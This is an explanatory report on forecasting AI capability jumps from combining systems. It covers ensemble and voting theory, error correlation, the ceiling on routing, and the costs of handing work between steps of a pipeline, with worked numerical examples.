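# Forecasting capability jumps from combining different AI systems

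## Combining AI systems and forecasting what they can do

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are usually single-system forecasts, which extend the past record of the best system available at each date. But people often use several AI systems together. A company may send each customer question to the model that handles that kind best, and a mathematician may use one program to propose a proof and another to check it. When the systems have different strengths, the group may solve problems that no member can solve alone, and a single-system forecast will then predict those abilities later than they arrive. Whether that error matters depends on how much better the combination performs than its best member and how soon a single system catches up.

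### Uneven strengths

Today's AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents, AI programs that do multi-step software work, speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model).

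Combining AI systems helps only if they have different strengths and weaknesses. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the tasks that models can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software work, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Combining models that share this weakness will not correct it. Combinations are more promising when the systems are good at different things, as in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), where one system solved the algebra and number theory problems and another solved the geometry. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) notes that the relative strengths of general-purpose models also vary by type of task, and that users rarely know in advance which model suits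 a given problem.

Such differences arise partly because developers train on different data, choose different architectures (the internal layout of a model) and attach different tools. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, add that software written around a model for one field may make it less useful elsewhere, so agents can specialise even when they start from similar models. The deepest difference is probably between neural and symbolic systems. A neural network learns patterns from examples and can suggest promising ideas, but they may be wrong. A symbolic program, such as a deduction engine or a proof checker, applies written rules exactly and can only reach conclusions that follow from them. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a symbolic program.

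Models from different providers still tend to fail on many of the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers and measured their error correlation (ρ), which is how strongly two models' failures coincide, averaged over pairs. On a mix of standard tests, ρ was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) therefore chooses teams based on the quality of each member, how far the members' errors diverge, and how differently they make predictions.

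### Four ways to combine systems

Selection returns one member's answer. A router picks which system should handle a given problem, a vote returns the most common answer, and a cascade runs a cheap system first, then calls a stronger one if the first system's confidence appears low. Averaging applies to numbers. If one system gives a 60% chance of rain and another gives 80%, the average is 70%. In fusion, a model reads several answers and writes a new one.

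A pipeline gives different steps of one task to different systems. Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report produced this way. One agent searches for market news and company filings, a second extracts revenue and income from the filings, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinating agent writes the summary. In their example, no single agent could have produced the report.

Selection can only return an answer that one of its members gave, so it fails when every member is wrong. The other methods can still succeed, because the average of two wrong numbers can be right, and a fusion or a pipeline can produce an answer that no member had.

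### A ten-problem example

Suppose two systems attempt the same ten problems. System A solves problems 1 to 6 and system B solves problems 5 to 8.

| Problems | System A | System B | At least one solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | solves | fails | yes |
| 5–6 | solves | solves | yes |
| 7–8 | fails | solves | yes |
| 9–10 | fails | fails | no |

A is the best single system, with a score of 6. Union coverage, the share of problems that at least one system solves, is 8 out of 10. Some papers call it the oracle score, because a router would reach it only by always picking a system that solves the problem whenever one exists. The joint failure rate (β) is the share of problems that every system gets wrong. Every system fails problems 9 and 10, so β is 0.2, and union coverage is 1 − β. A single-system forecast starts from 6, and selection could add at most 2.

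A working combination rarely collects the whole difference. The realised share is the fraction that it does collect:

realised share = (combination's score − best single score) ÷ (union coverage − best single score)

A router that sends problem 7 to B and everything else to A scores 7, a realised share of one half. Choosing by coin toss for each problem scores 5 on average, which is worse than using A throughout, so the realised share is minus one half. Real routers can have realised shares close to zero. One that Chen trained raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6% on questions outside its training data, a realised share of about 9%, but the margin of error includes no gain.

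Adding systems raises union coverage but may not raise the score. Suppose a system C solves problem 9 and gives confident wrong answers to the rest. Union coverage rises to 9, but the router can now choose C's wrong answers on the other problems. *OrchSLM* (2026) found that as a pool grew to seven small language models, union coverage kept rising, while routed accuracy typically peaked at three or four models.

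Pipelines can exceed union coverage. If problem 10 has two steps, and A can do only the first and B only the second, neither can solve it alone, but the pair can. With perfect routing on the other problems, the pair scores 9 and the realised share is 1.5.

Language models often give different answers when someone repeats a question, so "A solves problem 7" is usually a matter of probability, which the example ignores. If two models each solve a problem half the time, independently of each other, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, but a router that must choose a model before seeing any answer succeeds only 50% of the time. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) separates these two quantities. Chance can also have a large effect on the result of a single run. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), union coverage for one pair of models ranged from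 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which one answer from each model was counted.

### How forecasters follow the best single system

The simplest single-system forecast takes one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), plots the best score at each date and extends the line. This stops working as scores approach 100%, so forecasters also merge many benchmarks into one index. The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, in which each model has one capability number C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

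expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the resulting series to make simple forecasts of future capability.

The formula cannot represent the gains in the ten-problem example. Because every slope is positive, a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. System A would therefore rank above system B on all of them, and B's success on problems 7 and 8 would count as noise. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, which recover some of the lost detail.

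Other forecasts track the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR estimates how long experts need for each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made from such figures in January 2026. The leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, but by March thought even that was much too low. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,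 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Where a single system ends

Systems that forecasters call single models already combine a model with other software. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its loop of actions. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for one model and up to 15% for another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models under different scaffolds, and in their data the scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the model did. They say a scaffold may include search tools, memory, majority voting and even calls to other models, so there is no clear boundary between one system and several.

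A workable definition is that a combination joins separately built systems, each of which can attempt at least part of the task by itself. A language model with a web browser and a calculator is one system. So is a model that answers ten times and votes among its answers, or one that acts as planner, critic and coder in turn, because all of its roles draw on the same training. A router over models from two developers is a combination, and so is a language model joined to a deduction engine that can prove theorems alone. A product that switches between separately trained models is also a combination, even if a leaderboard lists it under one name. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that dividing work is easiest to defend when the parts truly differ, for instance in their models, sensors, permissions or expertise.

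Without such a boundary, gains from extra computation can be mistaken for gains from combining systems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents the same budget of thinking tokens, the units of text a model produces while working out an answer. The single agents matched or beat the groups, except when they could no longer make good use of the material they were given. A fair test compares a combination with the best single system on the same budget.

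### What counts as a jump

A jump is a gain that is well above trend or crosses an important threshold. We can measure a gain in months of progress at the trend rate. Suppose time horizons double every four months. A combination that doubles the best system's horizon is then four months ahead of the trend, which few people would call a jump. One that multiplies the horizon by eight is a year ahead. A combination's lead time is the number of months between when it reaches a level of capability and when a single system does.

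Measurement error can hide a gain of this sort or make one appear where there is none. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but they could still miss a doubling. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Benchmark scores also rise unevenly with capability. On Epoch AI's scale, a rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72% on the ARC-AGI test but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, so a large jump on one benchmark may reflect an ordinary increase in capability.

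Single AI systems can improve faster than their past trend without being combined. Epoch AI documented a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024. A combination's advantage has to be measured against this changing baseline, so it will look smaller in a year when single models improve quickly.

Even a small gain may matter a lot if it crosses a threshold. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A combination that raises success from 97% to 98.5% would barely show on a trend line but could make such a task worth automating.

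### Will combinations stay ahead?

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that combinations of AI systems may reach general ability before any single system does. In their "patchwork" hypothesis, artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task that humans can routinely do) appears as a network of specialised agents, none of them general. Part of their argument is that leading models cost too much for most tasks, so cheaper specialists should multiply, and that shared communication standards let agents find and use one another's skills. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that assigns the work. Someone forecasting only individual models would miss a sudden change, because none of those models need have improved. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) takes the related position that a model's value depends on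 its role within a collective.

There is some evidence that choosing among models can improve on the best single model. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) tested 14 models on 294 queries across seven task types and three languages. Perfect selection of a model for each query beat the best single model by 31 queries. Picking the best model for each task type recovered 19 of those 31, although the study made and evaluated those picks on the same data.

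The rival expectation is that single models will soon learn to do whatever a combination can. Developers can train the next model on almost any skill that a computer can grade, and a stronger model needs less help. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared one agent with a planner-and-executor pair on business software. The pair modestly helped weaker models, and the study concluded that such pairings mainly make up for a model's limitations. Coordination also has a drawback, since agents must compress what they know into messages to each other, as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) points out. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, the best single model already scored 96.13%, and union coverage was less than two percentage points higher.

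That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score near 100% leaves little for any partner to add. Chen found a 4.4-point gap between the best model and union coverage on a mix of largely solved tests, and a 12-point gap on a harder one. The potential gain from combining models seems to grow as tasks get harder, though Chen's routers achieved almost none of it on the easier mix.

Both camps can accept that a combination of AI systems may outperform single models when it is first built, but they disagree about how long the lead lasts. If single models catch up quickly, the lead should shrink as they improve, and forecasters can ignore a lead of a few months because it is hard to distinguish from error in the trend. If combinations stay ahead, the lead should persist on each new set of harder tasks, and forecasts based on single systems will keep predicting capabilities later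 than they arrive, by about the length of the lead.

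## Theory: when pooled answers beat the best single system

How much a combination can outperform its best member depends on how the members' errors overlap. Statisticians and computer scientists worked out most of the theory before large language models existed, for groups of simpler predictors called ensembles. The theory differs for averages, votes and relays, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

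### Averaging numerical answers

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for the squared error of an average:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

The spread, or ambiguity, is the mean squared difference between the members' predictions and their average. The proof is to write each member's error as its difference from the average plus the average's own error, square it, and take the mean over all members. The cross terms cancel because differences from an average sum to zero.

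Suppose two systems put the probability of an event at 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens, so the true value is 1. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. The average forecast is 0.75, and each system is 0.15 away from it, so the spread is 0.15² = 0.0225. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. This is lower than the mean error of the two systems but much higher than the error of the 0.9 forecast.

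Because the spread is never negative, the average's squared error is never larger than the mean of its members' squared errors, but it can be larger than the best member's. Suppose now that 0.6 and 0.9 are estimates of a quantity whose true value is 0.7. The spread is still 0.0225, but the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, and the average's squared error is 0.0025, a quarter of the better system's. With two equally weighted systems, the average beats the better one on a given question only if they err in opposite directions, as they do here, and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

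The formula also holds for weighted averages, as long as the weights sum to one. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the best weight for a member may be zero if it is very inaccurate or too similar to the rest. With ideal weights, an average is never worse than its best member, because it could give that member all the weight. But finding those weights requires knowing how accurate each member is, which can't be estimated without correct answers, although the spread can be estimated from the predictions alone.

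### Members of the same kind and of different kinds

Ueda and Nakano extended this analysis in 1996 to the error that one should expect over many possible training runs. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, give their result for m systems, leaving aside noise in the data:

expected squared error = squared bias + (1/m) × mean variance + (1 − 1/m) × mean covariance

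Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all training runs. Variance is how much a system's prediction changes from one run to another, and covariance is how much two systems' predictions change together. If every system has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance and covariance terms for an average of m systems add up to σ²(r + (1 − r)/m). The first few added systems provide most of the benefit. With r at 0.5, averaging two systems lowers the variance of the combined prediction to 75% of σ² and averaging ten lowers it to 55%, but no number of systems can lower it below 50%.

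Averaging leaves bias unchanged if all the members belong to the same family, such as neural networks with one architecture and one training method, however many members there are. Wood and colleagues prove that if the families differ enough, the pooled answer has less bias than the average member. This is a reason to expect more from mixing different kinds of system than from running one kind many times, although the comparison is again with the average member, not the best.

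Their own formula covers more ways of scoring a prediction:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

It applies to both squared error and cross-entropy, a common penalty for probability forecasts, provided that the rule for combining predictions matches the penalty. The matching rule for squared error is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy, it is the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This rule combines 0.7 and 0.97 into about 0.90, whereas the ordinary mean gives 0.835.

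Diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, and they rarely do. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small neural networks with ensembles of larger ones on images of handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because each had lower bias and variance.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majority voting. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of nine 73.3%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than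 half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

Mattei and Garreau (2025), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, found a similar split for ensembles whose members are all expected to perform equally well. Adding members is guaranteed to improve average performance only if the loss is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards everywhere, as squared error does. Under nonconvex losses, such as counting answers as right or wrong, good ensembles keep getting better as they grow and bad ones keep getting worse.

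AI systems do not meet Condorcet's condition of independence, because they tend to find the same questions hard. For example, suppose half the questions on a yes-or-no test are easy and half are misleading. Each system is right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the misleading ones, so each scores 60% overall. Within each half, the systems err independently. A majority vote of three systems then scores 97.2% on the easy half but 21.6% on the misleading half, or 59.4% overall, slightly worse than one system alone. As more systems vote, the majority's score approaches 100% on the easy half and zero on the misleading half, so its overall score falls towards 50%.

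The error correlation ρ in this example is 0.375, below the 0.46 Chen measured between models from different providers, so the example does not depend on an unusually strong correlation.

Voting can still help when systems' errors are correlated. Chen also gives a formula, due to Turkmen and colleagues, for questions whose difficulty varies smoothly. In this single-factor model, a system's performance on a question is the sum of a part shared by all systems and a part of its own, both following a bell curve, and the system is right if the sum is high enough. With the same 60% accuracy and the same ρ of 0.375, the majority of a very large group would be right about 63% of the time. Voting can therefore help on one test and hurt on another even if accuracy and ρ are the same on both.

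### Why measures of diversity predict little

One response to correlated errors is to measure the diversity of each available group and choose the most diverse. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) examines ten such measures for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Some compare members two at a time, as ρ does, while others describe the whole group, for example by how much the number of correct members varies from item to item.

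The measures closely tracked the vote's gain over the best member in simulations where all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally correlated, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Kuncheva and Whitaker then let the pairs differ by listing all 563 patterns in which three classifiers can each label exactly 18 of 30 items correctly, and for most measures the correlation fell to about 0.52. They also built 14,700 teams of three classifiers from real breast cancer records, giving each member different measurements from the same images. The correlations with the gain from voting were weaker still, between 0.17 and 0.38 in size.

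One of the 563 patterns helps to explain this. The members' errors have a slightly negative average correlation (−0.06), so the team counts as diverse. Each member is right on 18 of the 30 items, and at least one member is right on every item, so union coverage is 30. But the majority is right on only 17 items, one fewer than each member, so the vote's realised share is below zero.

The problem is that some correct votes are wasted. A majority of three needs two correct votes on an item, so a third adds nothing, and one alone is not enough. Of the team's 54 correct votes, 20 are wasted. If every correct vote fell on an item that exactly one other member also got right, the same 54 votes would make the majority correct on 27 items. In the worst arrangement, it would be correct on only 12. The majority's accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 90% with no change in any member's accuracy.

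Many diversity measures also treat right and wrong answers alike. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the example of two classifiers that are always right and one that is always wrong. This team has the maximum score on an entropy-based diversity measure, and its vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with another that is always wrong leaves the diversity score unchanged but makes the vote always wrong.

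Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures on two data sets and found that only two tracked the accuracy of majority votes reasonably well. These were the double-fault measure, which is the share of items that both members of a pair get wrong, and the measure of how difficulty varies between items. This did not surprise them, because both measures are already indirectly connected to accuracy. Wood and colleagues later proved more generally that when answers count only as right or wrong, no one can calculate the gain over the average member from the answers alone, whatever rule combines them, because the gain always depends on which answers are correct.

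Kuncheva and Whitaker thought the link between diversity and team accuracy might be stronger for methods such as boosting, which trains each new member mainly on the items that earlier members got wrong. But someone who picks a team of language models because they often disagree still needs to test that team on graded questions.

### Does diversity trump ability?

In 2004 Hong and Page made a much bolder claim, that "diversity trumps ability". They said they had proved that a randomly chosen group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* reports that the claim has been presented to NASA, cited by the US Geological Survey and used in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces.

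The model behind the claim is a relay. As *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* describes it, one agent improves a solution until it gets stuck, another agent continues from that point, and the group stops when no member can find anything better. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, reduces the theorem's assumptions to the following:

- Every agent working alone sometimes stops short of the best solution.
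- All the agents working together always reach the best solution.
- One agent is better on average than every other.
- Several copies of an agent do no better than one copy.

Thompson explains the proof with six kinds of agent and a die, where each roll selects one agent. A group chosen by 50 rolls almost certainly includes all six kinds, so it always finds the best solution. A second group consists of the 50 best agents from 10,000 rolls. These are almost certainly 50 copies of the same top agent, which sometimes gets stuck, so the random group performs better.

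On this reading, the theorem does little more than repeat its assumptions. Thompson adds that it is false as originally stated, because it also needs the condition that no two solutions have equal value. She also objects that it cannot guide hiring, since employers cannot clone applicants. This objection matters less for software, which is easy to copy. But if a program gives the same result every time, running 50 copies of it is no better than running one, so the theorem compares the random group with a very weak baseline.

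Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Agents looked for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle, and each agent could move ahead by three step lengths chosen from 1 to 20. Of the 6,840 possible agents, ten chosen at random outperformed the ten that performed best individually. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves search algorithms. Teams she built to have the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

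The example teams Thompson prints suggest another explanation. The ten best agents have only 10 different step lengths between them, while the ten random agents have 19 of the 20 possible. A relay stops only when no member's step leads to a higher value, so the random team stops only at a point at least as high as 19 others, while the team of top agents may stop at a point at least as high as 10 others.

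Hong and Page's measure does not capture this. It compares agents position by position, so the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different, and a team can reach the maximum score with only ten step lengths. Thompson's test is good evidence against that measure, but it does not rule out that variety in the steps themselves produced the result. That explanation would fit Page's earlier argument in *Making the Difference* that the benefit of diversity in problem solving comes from tools that are worth more together than separately.

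Studies of human and animal groups do not support a general rule about whether diversity or individual ability matters more. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that diversity has mattered more when groups estimate a quantity, while individual ability has tended to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems.

Hong and Page assume that every agent can tell whether a new solution is better than the old one. Their critics and defenders have said less about this assumption than about others, but it is the most demanding one for AI systems. A proof checker or a set of software tests can sometimes provide that information, but many tasks have no similar check. Where one exists, agents that take turns improving a solution can reach solutions that none of them would reach alone.

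### The ceiling on selection

Because selection fails whenever every member is wrong, union coverage, 1 − β, is the ceiling on its accuracy. The accuracy of the best single system is 1 − Pr(best system wrong), where Pr stands for probability. Chen subtracts one from the other to get the largest possible gain:

largest gain = (1 − β) − (1 − Pr(best system wrong)) = Pr(best system wrong) − β

For the ten-problem example, this gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, or two problems. The limit also applies to debates between models if the debate ends with one of the members' own answers.

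A low β does not guarantee a large gain. If the best system is wrong on 3% of questions and all systems are wrong together on 2%, the ceiling is 98% but selection can add only one percentage point. If the best system is wrong on 40% and all systems are wrong together on 20%, the ceiling is only 80% but selection could add 20 points. A forecast of the gain therefore depends on the share of questions that the best system gets wrong and some other system gets right.

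### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal the ceiling

Developers and researchers often report ρ, which is easy to calculate from pairs of systems. With only two systems, ρ and the two error rates are enough to work out β. Chen shows that this stops being true with three. In his example, each system is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. Four yes-or-no questions can produce those figures in two ways:

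| | No shared failure | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | all three right | all three wrong |
| Question 2 | only A right | only A wrong |
| Question 3 | only B right | only B wrong |
| Question 4 | only C right | only C wrong |
| Joint failure rate β | 0 | 1/4 |
| Perfect selection | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In both columns, every system scores two out of four, every pair fails together on exactly one question, and ρ is zero. No calculation based on pairs can distinguish the columns, yet β is 0 in one and 1/4 in the other. The last row shows that majority voting does worse where β is 0, because the correct answer is usually in the minority, and reaches the ceiling where β is 1/4. So β limits what a vote can achieve but does not predict how well it will do.

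The gap between ρ and β becomes more important in large pools. Chen explains this with a common-shock model. A share π of questions defeats every system at once, and on the remaining questions each system errs independently with probability α₀. For a pool of m systems,

error rate of each system = π + (1 − π)α₀

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ

Suppose that π is 5% and α₀ is 20%. Each system is then wrong on 24% of questions, and ρ is only about 0.17, so the pool looks promising. β is 8.8% with two systems and 5.03% with five, and adding more systems can never bring it below 5%. The largest gain from selection is 15.2 percentage points with two systems and 19.0 with five, and further systems add almost nothing. Five fully independent systems with the same error rate would all fail together on fewer than one question in a thousand.

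A forecaster who used the single-factor model would also be too optimistic. In that model, hard questions are hard for every system, but there is no question that every system is certain to get wrong, so β falls to zero as the pool grows. Chen proves that when the single-factor and common-shock models have the same error rate and the same ρ, they give the same β for a pair of systems, but the ratio between their values grows without limit as more systems are added. The single-factor model makes a similar but smaller error on real pools. On one mathematics benchmark, the β that Chen observed across 67 models was about 2.5 times the single-factor prediction.

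Chen acknowledges that most of the mathematics is older. Kuncheva had described the ceiling under the name "Oracle" and, with colleagues, had studied the limits of majority voting. Dekoninck and colleagues had worked out optimal routing and cascading for language models. Statisticians have long known that pairwise statistics do not determine how three or more variables behave together, and Marshall and Olkin published a model of shared failures in 1967. Chen's contribution is to apply these results to language models, measure β across many of them, and turn the ceiling into a practical test.

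### What a forecaster would have to measure

Calculating β requires every system's result on every question. Average scores and pairwise correlations are not enough. With the full results, a forecaster can count how often the best system fails and how often all the systems fail on the same question. The difference is the most that selecting among their answers could have gained over the best system.

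Chen's test adds a margin of error with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put confidence limits on a proportion. Suppose the best system answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and all the systems fail on the same 10. The measured room for improvement is then five percentage points. With 95% confidence, β, the rate at which every system fails, is at least about 2.7%. If the best system's true accuracy is 90%, no selection method could therefore gain more than about 7.3 points. There is no reason to build a router if running several systems costs more than a gain of that size is worth.

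A test needs many questions because joint failures may be rare. If β is 1%, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing no joint failure, and the ceiling would then appear to be 100%. Mistakes in the answer key make the ceiling appear too low, because every system appears to fail together. Chen tested models only on programming problems for which a known correct solution passed his own grader.

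A forecaster also needs to repeat the measurement over time, using the systems available at each date. In the common-shock example, suppose that new models cut α₀ from 20% to 5% but still fail on the same 5% of questions. Each system's error rate falls from 24% to about 10%, and the most that selection could add, even with a very large pool, falls from 19 percentage points to less than 5. The advantage of combining systems would shrink quickly, and a forecast based on a single system would soon be nearly right. The advantage would last longer if each new model solved questions that the others still missed.

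These figures give the possible gain. Measuring how much of it is realised requires running a real router or vote on questions not used to build it. The best single system should also be chosen on separate questions, because if it is chosen on the test itself, its lead will be partly luck. β sets no upper limit for averages, fusions and pipelines, so the only way to learn what they can do is to build them and score the results.

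## Theory: how dividing a task into steps can produce a jump

A pipeline's final answer may combine work from several members, so the ceiling on selection, 1 − β, does not apply to it. A pipeline still fails if it includes a step that no member can do, or if something important gets lost between steps.

### A two-step task

Suppose a task has two steps and a system must get both right. System A succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and at the second with probability 0.2. System B has the opposite strengths. If success at one step does not change the chance of success at the other, the chance of finishing is the product of the two probabilities:

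| First step | Second step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| A | B | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |

Selecting between whole attempts gains much less than dividing the task. If A and B each attempt the whole task independently, at least one succeeds 1 − 0.82² = 33% of the time. The pipeline does half as much work and finishes the task 81% of the time, which gives a realised share of about 4.3.

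The advantage grows with the number of steps. If a task has four steps that alternate between the two kinds, each system alone finishes it 3% of the time (0.18²), while the pipeline finishes it 66% of the time (0.9⁴). At the same success rate, the pipeline can complete chains about eight times as long as either system can alone. If time horizons double every four months, an eightfold increase equals a year of progress.

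A chart of the best single system would not show this gain. Before B exists, the best score on the two-step task is 18%. When B comes out, it also scores 18%, so the line stays flat, although the two systems together could now finish 81% of such tasks. The same jump could also happen years after B comes out, if it takes that long for someone to find a good way to pass work between A and B.

### What a handoff costs

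Let h be the probability that a handoff preserves everything the next step needs. The pair then finishes the two-step task with probability 0.81h, which beats A alone if h is above 0.18 ÷ 0.81 = 0.22. The pair would still do slightly better than A if three in four handoffs failed. To beat the 33% from two separate attempts, h must be above 0.40.

A four-step task needs three handoffs, so the pair's chance of success is 0.66h³ and the break-even value of h rises to 0.37. For very long chains it approaches 0.47. These thresholds are low only because A and B have such different strengths. If each system's weak step succeeded with probability 0.8, either could finish the two-step task alone 72% of the time, and the pair would need h above 0.89 to do better.

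Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured the loss from handoffs between copies of one small language model, gpt-oss-20b, that were keeping a running balance through a list of transactions. At each handoff, one copy wrote a note and the next copy started from it. The loss over roughly the next five transactions was equivalent to an h of about 0.93 when the notes averaged 137 tokens and 0.985 when they averaged 255. These estimates are very uncertain. For notes of intermediate length, the 95% interval runs from no loss to an h of about 0.84. Different models might also misread each other's notes more often than copies of the same model do.

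*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* also makes a theoretical case for leaving all the work to one agent, based on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. When one agent summarizes its material for another, the summary cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material does. A single agent with all the material could write the same summary and then do whatever the receiver would have done, so its lowest achievable error is no higher. As Anchan and Sen point out, this guarantee assumes that the agent uses its material perfectly, and groups did better in the paper's own tests when that material was heavily corrupted. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for hierarchies of agents and concludes that they are needed only when some constraint, such as a limit on how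 much text one agent can read, makes it impossible or too expensive to put everything in one place.

Both proofs assume that the single agent can apply any decision rule to its information, but System A cannot. It may have all of B's information and still fail the second step four times in five. The argument is therefore strong against dividing a task among copies of one model but weak against dividing it among models with different skills.

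Even copies can gain from a division if a model becomes less accurate as its context (the text it has to keep in view) grows. Anchan and Sen call this loss the attention tax and weigh it against the handoff tax. In the simplest version of their model, each step's loss, the negative logarithm of its success probability, rises in a straight line with the length of the context. Handing over to a fresh copy after every step then pays once the number of steps exceeds

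2(t + λs) ÷ (λk)

Here t is the handoff tax (−ln h), λ is the extra loss per token of context, s is the length of the note and k is the number of tokens that each step adds. With the illustrative values t = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400, dividing the task reduces the total loss if the task has at least 22 steps.

They tested the model on the transaction task, using lists of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They compared a single copy working alone with a chain in which a new copy took over every five transactions. The chain got the final balance right on 64%, 18% and 10% of lists, against 49%, 4% and 0% for the single copy. They then calculated the model's figures from the single copy's runs and a separate measurement of handoffs. In these figures, the chain also does better at all three lengths, and the break-even point is about 10 transactions. They did not test shorter lists, where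 the model implies the single copy would do better. A forecaster should credit this gain to the single system, because it came from clearing the context and not from combining different strengths.

### A proposer and a checker

In one kind of pipeline, a proposer suggests answers and a checker accepts or rejects each one. Suppose a language model has a 5% chance of writing a correct proof on each independent attempt, and a proof checker accepts every correct proof and nothing else. The pair succeeds 40% of the time within 10 attempts and 92% of the time within 50. Without the checker, someone who picked one of the 50 proofs at random would be right 5% of the time. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry program, is of this type. Its language model suggests constructions, and its symbolic engine looks for a proof.

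The checker has to be very reliable, because in this example wrong proofs outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1. If it accepts 1% of the wrong ones, the first proof it accepts is correct 84% of the time. If it accepts 10% of them, that falls to 34%. The proposer also needs some chance of solving each problem. A model with a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest averages 5%, but it can't solve more than half the problems however many attempts it makes.

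A second language model can act as the checker, but it may have the same blind spots as the proposer. Anchan and Sen account for this by multiplying the share of errors the checker would normally catch by the probability that it does not share the cause of the error. Suppose a step fails 20% of the time, the checker normally catches 90% of failures, and each caught failure gets one retry that is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The failure rate falls to 5.6%. If the checker shares the cause of half the errors, it catches only 45% of them, and the failure rate falls only to 12.8%. A symbolic program should share few of a neural network's weaknesses, so in theory neurosymbolic pairs should work better than pairs of language models wherever such a program exists.

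### The patchwork hypothesis

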